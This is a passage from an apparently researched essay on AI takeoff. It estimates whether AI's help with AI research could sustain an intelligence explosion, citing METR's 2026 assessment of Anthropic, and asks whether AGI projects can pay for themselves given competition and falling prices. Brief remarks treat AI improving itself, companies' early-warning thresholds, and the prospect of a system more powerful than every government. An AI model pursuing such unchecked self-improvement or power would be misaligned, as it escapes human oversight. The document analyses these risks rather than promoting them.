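A system that was good only at AI research could quickly benefit other fields if it discovered a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but they think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

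Value can still affect speed through money. If more capable AI earns more, its developer can buy more chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic loops to a rearranged version of their condition. In this version, the AI research loop from the 0.88 example contributes 0.48 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.8, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.2 to sustain an acceleration. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

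But these loops depend on private value. A company that made a billion dollars from AI that helps people cheat could buy as many chips as one that made a billion from a new antibiotic. A company that gave the antibiotic away might do far more good but have no money for chips.

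## How strong the feedback in AI research is

In 2026 researchers began quantifying how much AI helps with AI research and how quickly that research gets harder, though much of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic.

### Nine per cent where fifteen is needed

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to measure capability. They calculate that an acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since companies started using coding agents. At that strength, progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, so the feedback alone could not produce a fast takeoff.

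The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year. A year's progress multiplies research productivity by eight if each point raises it by 15 per cent, or by 3.6 if each point raises it by 9 per cent. AI's help is therefore already large, but the research is getting harder faster than that help is growing.

Cunningham and colleagues call the 9 per cent figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It depends on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it is too high if those reports are exaggerated. If engineers say their output has quadrupled when it has only doubled, for example, the gain per point is 4.4 per cent instead of 9. Engineering is also only part of research, and a company whose engineers work much faster may still be slow to choose its next experiment.

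However, the gain per point has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

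Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimated what the eightfold rise implies. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also strong, since the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied produced far more code with AI agents but only somewhat more releases.

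In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its employees how much its model Mythos Preview increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is a little lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that for a true fourfold speedup, AI would have to be as useful as making every technical employee four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Redwood considers this very unlikely.

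Part of the problem is that working faster doesn't always produce proportionally more value. In an AI usage survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This makes sense if people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might make ten charts in the time one used to take, when she needed only two.

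Surveys can also be badly designed. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Tests avoid some of these problems. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, but notes that nobody has audited the company's figures. This is impressive progress on a task that matters for AI research, but the task is unusually easy to check, since a computer only has to run the code and time it.

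### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and what might stop it from continuing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

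METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, algorithms, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

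Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

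The interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly accelerated.

The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public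 models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, given in Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The lower figure fits better with Epoch's index, on which the best models from all companies have improved at a fairly steady pace since 2024. Part of Anthropic's acceleration could come from catching up after a slow start.

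This slow start is one of METR's reasons for thinking 1.9 might be too high. Another is that AECI mostly measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model could become much better at fixing a program that fails a test without becoming much better at deciding which program to write. But METR also saw signs that 1.9 might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and AECI seemed at times to have understated the models' growing effects in the real world.

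### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

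This is a reasonable defence of some secrecy, since publishing a method for faster AI research could cause the acceleration that worries METR. But the secrecy means outsiders cannot verify the conclusion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and might have gained from appearing to be ahead.

Anthropic publicly reported a smaller speedup than METR did. In an August report on the risks of its models, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's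 judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

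### How much of the speedup is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than feedback from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If so, without AI's extra help Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of 1.9 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It is much less sure about other causes, but thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the company's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup to credit to AI.

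A new technique can speed up AI progress for a while even if AI contributes nothing to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch fitted several curves to past results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

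The interviews at Anthropic do suggest how AI could be responsible this time. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. AI mostly helps people in this way and rarely does research independently, though METR saw some signs that independent work would soon matter more.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees gave a much higher figure, answering with emoji that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times as productive in October. According to the Indian Express, this was twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed is different from the company's. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of twelve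 still has to wait a week for the training run to finish.

### Twice as fast but below the threshold

METR's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI's feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. The threshold for sustaining one assumes that the company stops adding people and chips, and Anthropic is still adding both. METR found that training compute was not growing *faster* than before, but it could still have been growing quickly.

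Suppose all progress comes from research, and each point of capability makes further progress 15 per cent harder. Without AI, a company adds enough people and chips to gain 8 points a year. If AI then makes research 7 per cent more productive with each point of capability, the company speeds up until it is gaining 15.5 points a year, almost twice its earlier pace. Its pace then levels off, because research is again getting harder as fast as the added people, chips and AI can compensate.

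| Gain in research productivity per point | Eventual pace if people and chips keep growing | Change in pace with each point if they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points a year | Falls by 13% |
| 7% | 15.5 points a year | Falls by 7% |
| 9% | 21 points a year | Falls by 5% |
| 13% | 64 points a year | Falls by 2% |
| 15% | Keeps rising | Stays the same |

We should therefore expect the pace of progress to roughly double if the feedback loop is about half as strong as it would need to be to sustain acceleration on its own. METR's result is good evidence that the feedback is substantial, assuming METR is right about the role of AI, but it does not show that progress could accelerate without more people and chips.

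The table also shows why a small further change could matter a lot. Going from no gain to 7 per cent adds fewer than 8 points a year, whereas going from 9 to 13 per cent adds more than 40. Progress could become very fast before the loop reached the threshold if companies could keep expanding. But their spending can probably rise only about tenfold more, so the fastest progress in the table might never have time to develop.

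Doubling the pace of AI progress is not enough for a fast takeoff unless superintelligence is already close to AGI. If the two are ten years apart at the old pace, takeoff still lasts five years. A doubling is also far too small to count as an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for fully automated research

Both results apply to research in which people still do much of the work. The other main estimate is of what would happen after AI had taken over all of it. The outcome would then depend largely on whether *r*, which measures how quickly research gets harder, stays above 1.

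Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, which would be an intelligence explosion.

The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 has a large effect on how far software would have to improve before progress became ten times as fast. The table shows this for the simple model of fully automated research, with no other limits. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes nine months, in line with the average since 2019. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is equivalent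 to one doubling about every nine months.

| *r* | Doublings needed | Total rise in efficiency | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 1,000,000-fold | 6.2 years |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1,000-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.9 | 7 | 130-fold | 2.4 years |

For the pace to increase tenfold in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take less than six months if *r* is 1.9, and only about two months if *r* is 1.2. Full automation might make the first doubling that fast. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

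At an *r* of 1.2, the estimate also assumes that researchers could keep finding improvements at the same rate until software was a million times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. If *r* fell below 1 after a thousandfold gain, the acceleration would stop when progress was only about three times as fast as at the start.

The economists Garicano and Imas estimate that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's figures also imply that progress takes more and more research. Garicano and Imas's estimate is a reason to doubt an explosion only to the extent that it suggests each doubling of efficiency needs at least twice as much research as the one before (an *r* of 1 or less).

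AI companies were also adding researchers and chips at the same time, so estimates of *r* based on the past may credit researchers with discoveries they could not have made without the additional chips.

### Chips for experiments

Whitfill and Wu studied in 2025 whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion driven by software alone. The answer depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues, summarising the limited data, write that such an explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If small experiments are enough, a shortage of chips need not prevent one.

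Suppose a useful test of a new algorithm takes 1 per cent of the computing power of a full training run, and a company's research chips could do the work of two full runs in three months. The company can then run 200 tests in that time. A million AI researchers might suggest better tests than a thousand people would, but they could still run only 200. If a test a hundred times smaller were just as informative, they could run 20,000.

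Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI might improve these predictions. This uncertainty matters more for a fast takeoff than the exact value of *r*, because a high *r* estimated from years when the chip supply was growing would be a poor guide to a future with a fixed supply.

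METR investigated Anthropic and found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis. Even if METR is right, its finding covers a year in which Anthropic can expect to get more chips, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

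Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A data shortage would matter less for AI research, where systems can learn from experiments they run and check themselves.

### How close AI is to doing the research itself

The estimates of *r* apply fully only once AI no longer needs people to do the research. The researcher Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the recent rise in the automated share of Anthropic's R&D work, from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. He projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

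Five months is a short period from which to predict the next sixteen. Companies also tend to automate the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer than the first. And Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had contributed.

Other forecasts are slightly later. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can complete research projects that take people months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

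OpenAI's tests give some reason to doubt that full automation is as close as the trend at Anthropic suggests. In September, the author Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the company's results on real research tasks had been flat. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If Naam is right, systems are improving much faster on standard tests than on the work that would let them build their own successors.

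This is compatible with METR's finding, because a system that cannot find the cause of a failed training run can still write the code for the next one, which gives a researcher more time to look for the cause. The flat results are stronger evidence against an early explosion, because people would still have to do the tasks AI cannot do, and this would limit the pace. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which such tasks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. They also say there is no data yet on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow everything else.

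Companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending between people, data and chips, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could check whether the 9 per cent is approaching 15 per cent without relying on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

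## Whether high value makes an AGI project viable

AI does not yet speed up research enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, so AI companies have to keep buying chips and hiring people. Premise 6 is that they can capture enough of the value they create to pay for these chips and people. But an AGI project could be worth an enormous amount to society and still fail, because "viable" can mean four different things.

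### Four senses of viability

A project could be called viable if it is technically possible, if investors will fund it until it works, if it will earn back what it cost, or if governments and the public will permit it. Examples from medicine and farming show that social value doesn't guarantee any of these.

A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be extremely valuable, but nobody knows how to make one. The American company Achaogen developed a useful new antibiotic and won approval for it in 2018. It filed for bankruptcy the next year, partly because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve and so buy very little of them. In 2024 a Philippine court stopped the commercial growing of golden rice over doubts about its safety. Scientists had engineered the rice to prevent blindness in children.

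Funding depends on how much a project pays and when. An investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year would pay up to $497 billion today for a guaranteed $1 trillion in five years, but less than $4 billion for the same sum in 40 years. The payoff from AGI is not guaranteed, and the investor may have to keep funding the project until it arrives.

### "Fund UberTool?"

In a 2008 blog post, "Fund UberTool?", reprinted in his debate volume with Yudkowsky, Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist deciding whether to fund a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others, and it wants to spend millions of dollars improving them. It might sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries.

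If success were worth $10 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $10 million. Hanson therefore asks what could convince an investor that the chance is even that high. Tools have often helped improve one another, but he notes that the resulting bursts of progress usually end quickly. At most three of these bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

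In a later post, Hanson imagines a business that has studied many mathematical models of demand for its product. In about half of them, demand explodes and a million-dollar investment returns billions. The business argues that the investment is a great one even if the chance of this is only 0.1 per cent. Hanson objects that very few million-dollar investments have ever done so well. If the true chance is one in 100,000, a $2 billion payoff is worth only $20,000 on average.

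Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did create enormous demand, so no general law rules that out. Hanson agreed that some things explode, but argued that being able to model an explosion is little evidence that one will happen.

Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the post appeared, raised more practical doubts. One wanted a working prototype, the opinion of outside experts, and founders who had put at least a fifth of their own wealth into the company. Another wanted to see useful products along the way. A third argued that tools do not improve in isolation, because their makers need money and feedback from outside users. A fourth asked what a share would be worth if UberTool became more powerful than every government, since nobody could then force it to pay its shareholders.

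Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives a mathematical reason to doubt the secret strategy. In his model, an AI project can improve its own software or do paid work to buy hardware. Suppose its intelligence depends on the product of its software and hardware, both start at 10, and it has enough effort to add 10 units. If it puts everything into software, the product is 20 × 10 = 200. If it spends half its effort earning money for hardware, the product is 15 × 15 = 225. A project that sells its services therefore improves faster than one that works alone, unless investors buy hardware for the project that works alone.

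Today's leading AI companies are much better investments than UberTool in this respect, because they have products and millions of users. But part of the UberTool plan remains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's offering document as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

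### Who keeps the gains

Even a successful project may keep only a little of the value it creates. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) studied the extra profits that companies made from innovation between 1948 and 2001. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, he estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit and nearly all the rest went to consumers. Innovators captured about 7 per cent at first, but this share shrank over time.

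At that rate, a company that spent $200 billion on research would have to create benefits worth about $9 trillion to earn it back. Customers would also have to cover the cost of running the AI.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average, and a company with a strong patent or very loyal customers can keep much more. But investors have made expensive mistakes by assuming that companies would. In his example, the "new economy" of the late 1990s makes up 5 per cent of output, and its productivity growth jumps from 5 to 15 per cent a year. Shares in these companies should have risen by about $6 trillion if the companies kept 90 per cent of the gains, but by only about $150 billion if they kept 2.2 per cent. The actual rise between 1995 and 2000 was close to $6 trillion. Many of those shares later collapsed, even though the internet proved extremely useful.

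Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, also concludes that innovators keep little of the value they create. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would get rich only while nobody else knew how, because once others learned, gold would become almost as cheap as lead.

### How long a lead lasts

An AI company is in a similar position. Suppose it spends $30 billion developing a model, which then earns $5 billion a month more than it costs to run. Once a rival offers an equally good model, competition pushes this margin close to zero. If that takes seven months, the company earns $35 billion and makes a $5 billion profit. If it takes three, the company earns $15 billion and loses half of what it spent. Customers prefer the second case because they get lower prices sooner.

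According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when information leaks and when competitors share technical standards or depend on one another for supplies.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought they could not easily do so, because systems with different designs would store even the concept of an apple in different forms. Hanson expected developers to converge on common standards, as they have with most technologies. Language models are evidence for Hanson's view, since one model can learn from text that another has generated, as Chinese models do from American ones.

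A lead of a given length is worth more in a fast takeoff, but rivals can use the leader's product to speed up their research. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best system private, as UberTool planned to, but then it would earn nothing from selling that system. Fast progress therefore helps a company keep its gains only if its rivals can't copy just as fast.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

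Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO). The figures in the table come from its offering document, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies' results for part of a year are usually unaudited.

OpenAI has published no such document. It filed its IPO plans confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from a leaked audited statement, which the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its newer figures are unaudited and come from press reports of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises. At least one of those reports relied on an unnamed source.

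| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $2.76 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.03 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $2.60 |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion | about $2.10 |

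An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business, including computing and staff, exceed its revenue. Anthropic's finances look very different by other measures. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Most of this loss came from bonds that investors could exchange for shares. The bonds rose in value as the company did, and that increase is recorded as a loss under accounting rules even though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because $3.9 billion more cash came in than went out over the same six months.

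The operating figures are a better guide to whether the business can support itself. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million from April to June and an operating loss of $567 million from July to September. It therefore made a small operating profit over the six months, even though it had not built a superintelligence.

The future payments are much larger. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year. If the remaining $826 billion were spread evenly over nine years, computing alone would cost about $92 billion a year, so its revenue has to keep growing. The company had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the IPO and a private sale of shares raised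 about $107 billion in November, mostly for the company. That should comfortably cover the next year's payments, but it would not make up for a decade of weak sales.

OpenAI's position looks weaker. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report that relays American press coverage, says that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue (roughly, monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $50 billion, almost the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its internal target. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it hopes to triple its yearly revenue to about $105 billion. If revenue grew by only half and costs stayed as planned, it would use up more than $90 billion in 2027. These figures come from unnamed sources and leaked forecasts.

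Investors are already influencing what OpenAI works on. According to NTV, its president, Greg Brockman, told employees that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, because the company would soon face the scrutiny that comes with being publicly traded. That would make it harder to justify research that might lead to AGI in ten years but earn nothing before then.

Some of the funding also comes from companies that profit by selling services to the AI developers they invest in. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, while Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's computing services, according to Daily Sabah. Google could therefore gain even if Anthropic's shares did badly. But if Anthropic's customers stopped paying, Google would lose as both an investor and a supplier.

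### Falling prices and free substitutes

Altman claims in *Three Observations* that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If so, a task that costs a customer one dollar today will cost ten cents next year, and the seller will have to sell ten times as much to earn the same revenue. The seller can still make a profit if the cost of running the AI falls as quickly. The figure comes from someone who sells AI, and the true rate varies with the task.

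More recent evidence is consistent with falling prices, though it doesn't show how fast they fall. OpenAI charges half as much for its new GPT-6.1 Terra model as for two others in its range, PYMNTS reports. The company told investors that earlier price cuts on its cheaper models had increased their use and that more cuts might follow, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

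Open models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. A business that offers someone else's open model has to cover the cost of running it but not of developing it. Many of the best open models come from Chinese developers, who are about six or seven months behind the American leaders. Their open models are probably at least that far behind, and may be further behind because a developer can keep its best system private.

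The company in the earlier example just recovers its $30 billion if its lead lasts about seven months. If its next model costs $90 billion to develop, it needs to earn almost $13 billion a month to recover that cost over a lead of the same length. AI companies can afford to keep replacing their models only if each new one is worth much more to customers than the last.

### When social costs become business costs

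A company can ignore harm to outsiders only until courts, governments or customers make it pay, which could happen through legal liability. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether courts will uphold contracts that limit Anthropic's liability. If an agent mistakenly ordered $5 million of steel for a building firm, a court might make the firm, the supplier or the AI company bear the loss, and insurance might not cover it.

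Regulation can shorten a company's lead. In the example with a seven-month lead, suppose a government requires three months of safety tests before release. If rivals learn mainly by studying the released model, they also have to wait, and the company keeps its seven months. But if they are working independently under a government that requires no tests, the lead shrinks to four months, and the company earns $20 billion on a $30 billion investment. Companies therefore have a financial reason to want the same rules for everyone. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's offering document that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

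Voters may also restrict data centres. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI helped Democrats sceptical of data centres make large gains in the American midterm elections. The moratorium on new data centres that Sanders wants would limit how much AI a company could sell, but it might help companies that already had plenty of chips, since new rivals could not get them.

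Finally, a company that decides its model is too dangerous to release loses the expected income but must still pay for much of its computing. Daily Sabah notes that many of Anthropic's agreements are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments due over the next year average about $1.3 billion a week, so roughly $8 billion would come due during a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced for its next model. Anthropic can use the chips for other work during the delay, so the real loss should be smaller. But a company with such large fixed payments has a strong reason to release a model despite doubts about its safety.

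### Whether AI can pay without a fast takeoff

The most useful evidence would be the revenue and costs of each individual model. If each model earns back its development costs before rivals match it, the business can survive however long superintelligence takes. Anthropic's recent results are encouraging, but they combine income from existing models with spending on future ones, and two good quarters can't show how the business would do once growth slows.

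It would also help to know whether customers stay when a company stops improving its models. NTV reports that OpenAI's sales stalled largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, attracted less interest than expected. This suggests that customers care a lot about having the best model. If so, a company could not save money by pausing research for a year. Anthropic's delay will provide a small test of this.

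Anthropic's share price does not seem to require superintelligence. The IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If investors eventually want an annual profit of 5 per cent of that, Anthropic must earn $75 billion a year. At Nordhaus's average rate, this requires AI that benefits society by about $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of world output. If Anthropic gets only a third of all AI developers' profits, the required benefit is about $10 trillion a year. AI that did a good share of office work might provide that much, even if it never became far better than people.

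If the cost of developing each new model kept rising faster than the income from it, investors would need a later system to be enormously more valuable to recover their money. They would also need it soon, because they would have to cover the losses until it arrived. A company in this position would in effect be betting on a fast takeoff.

Even if an AI company achieved a fast takeoff, its shareholders might not profit. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must legally balance profit against the benefit of humanity. If it built a superintelligence, its leaders could give much of the value away, or a government could take control of the system. Investors might do better in a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes very valuable while courts still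 enforce contracts and shareholders' rights.
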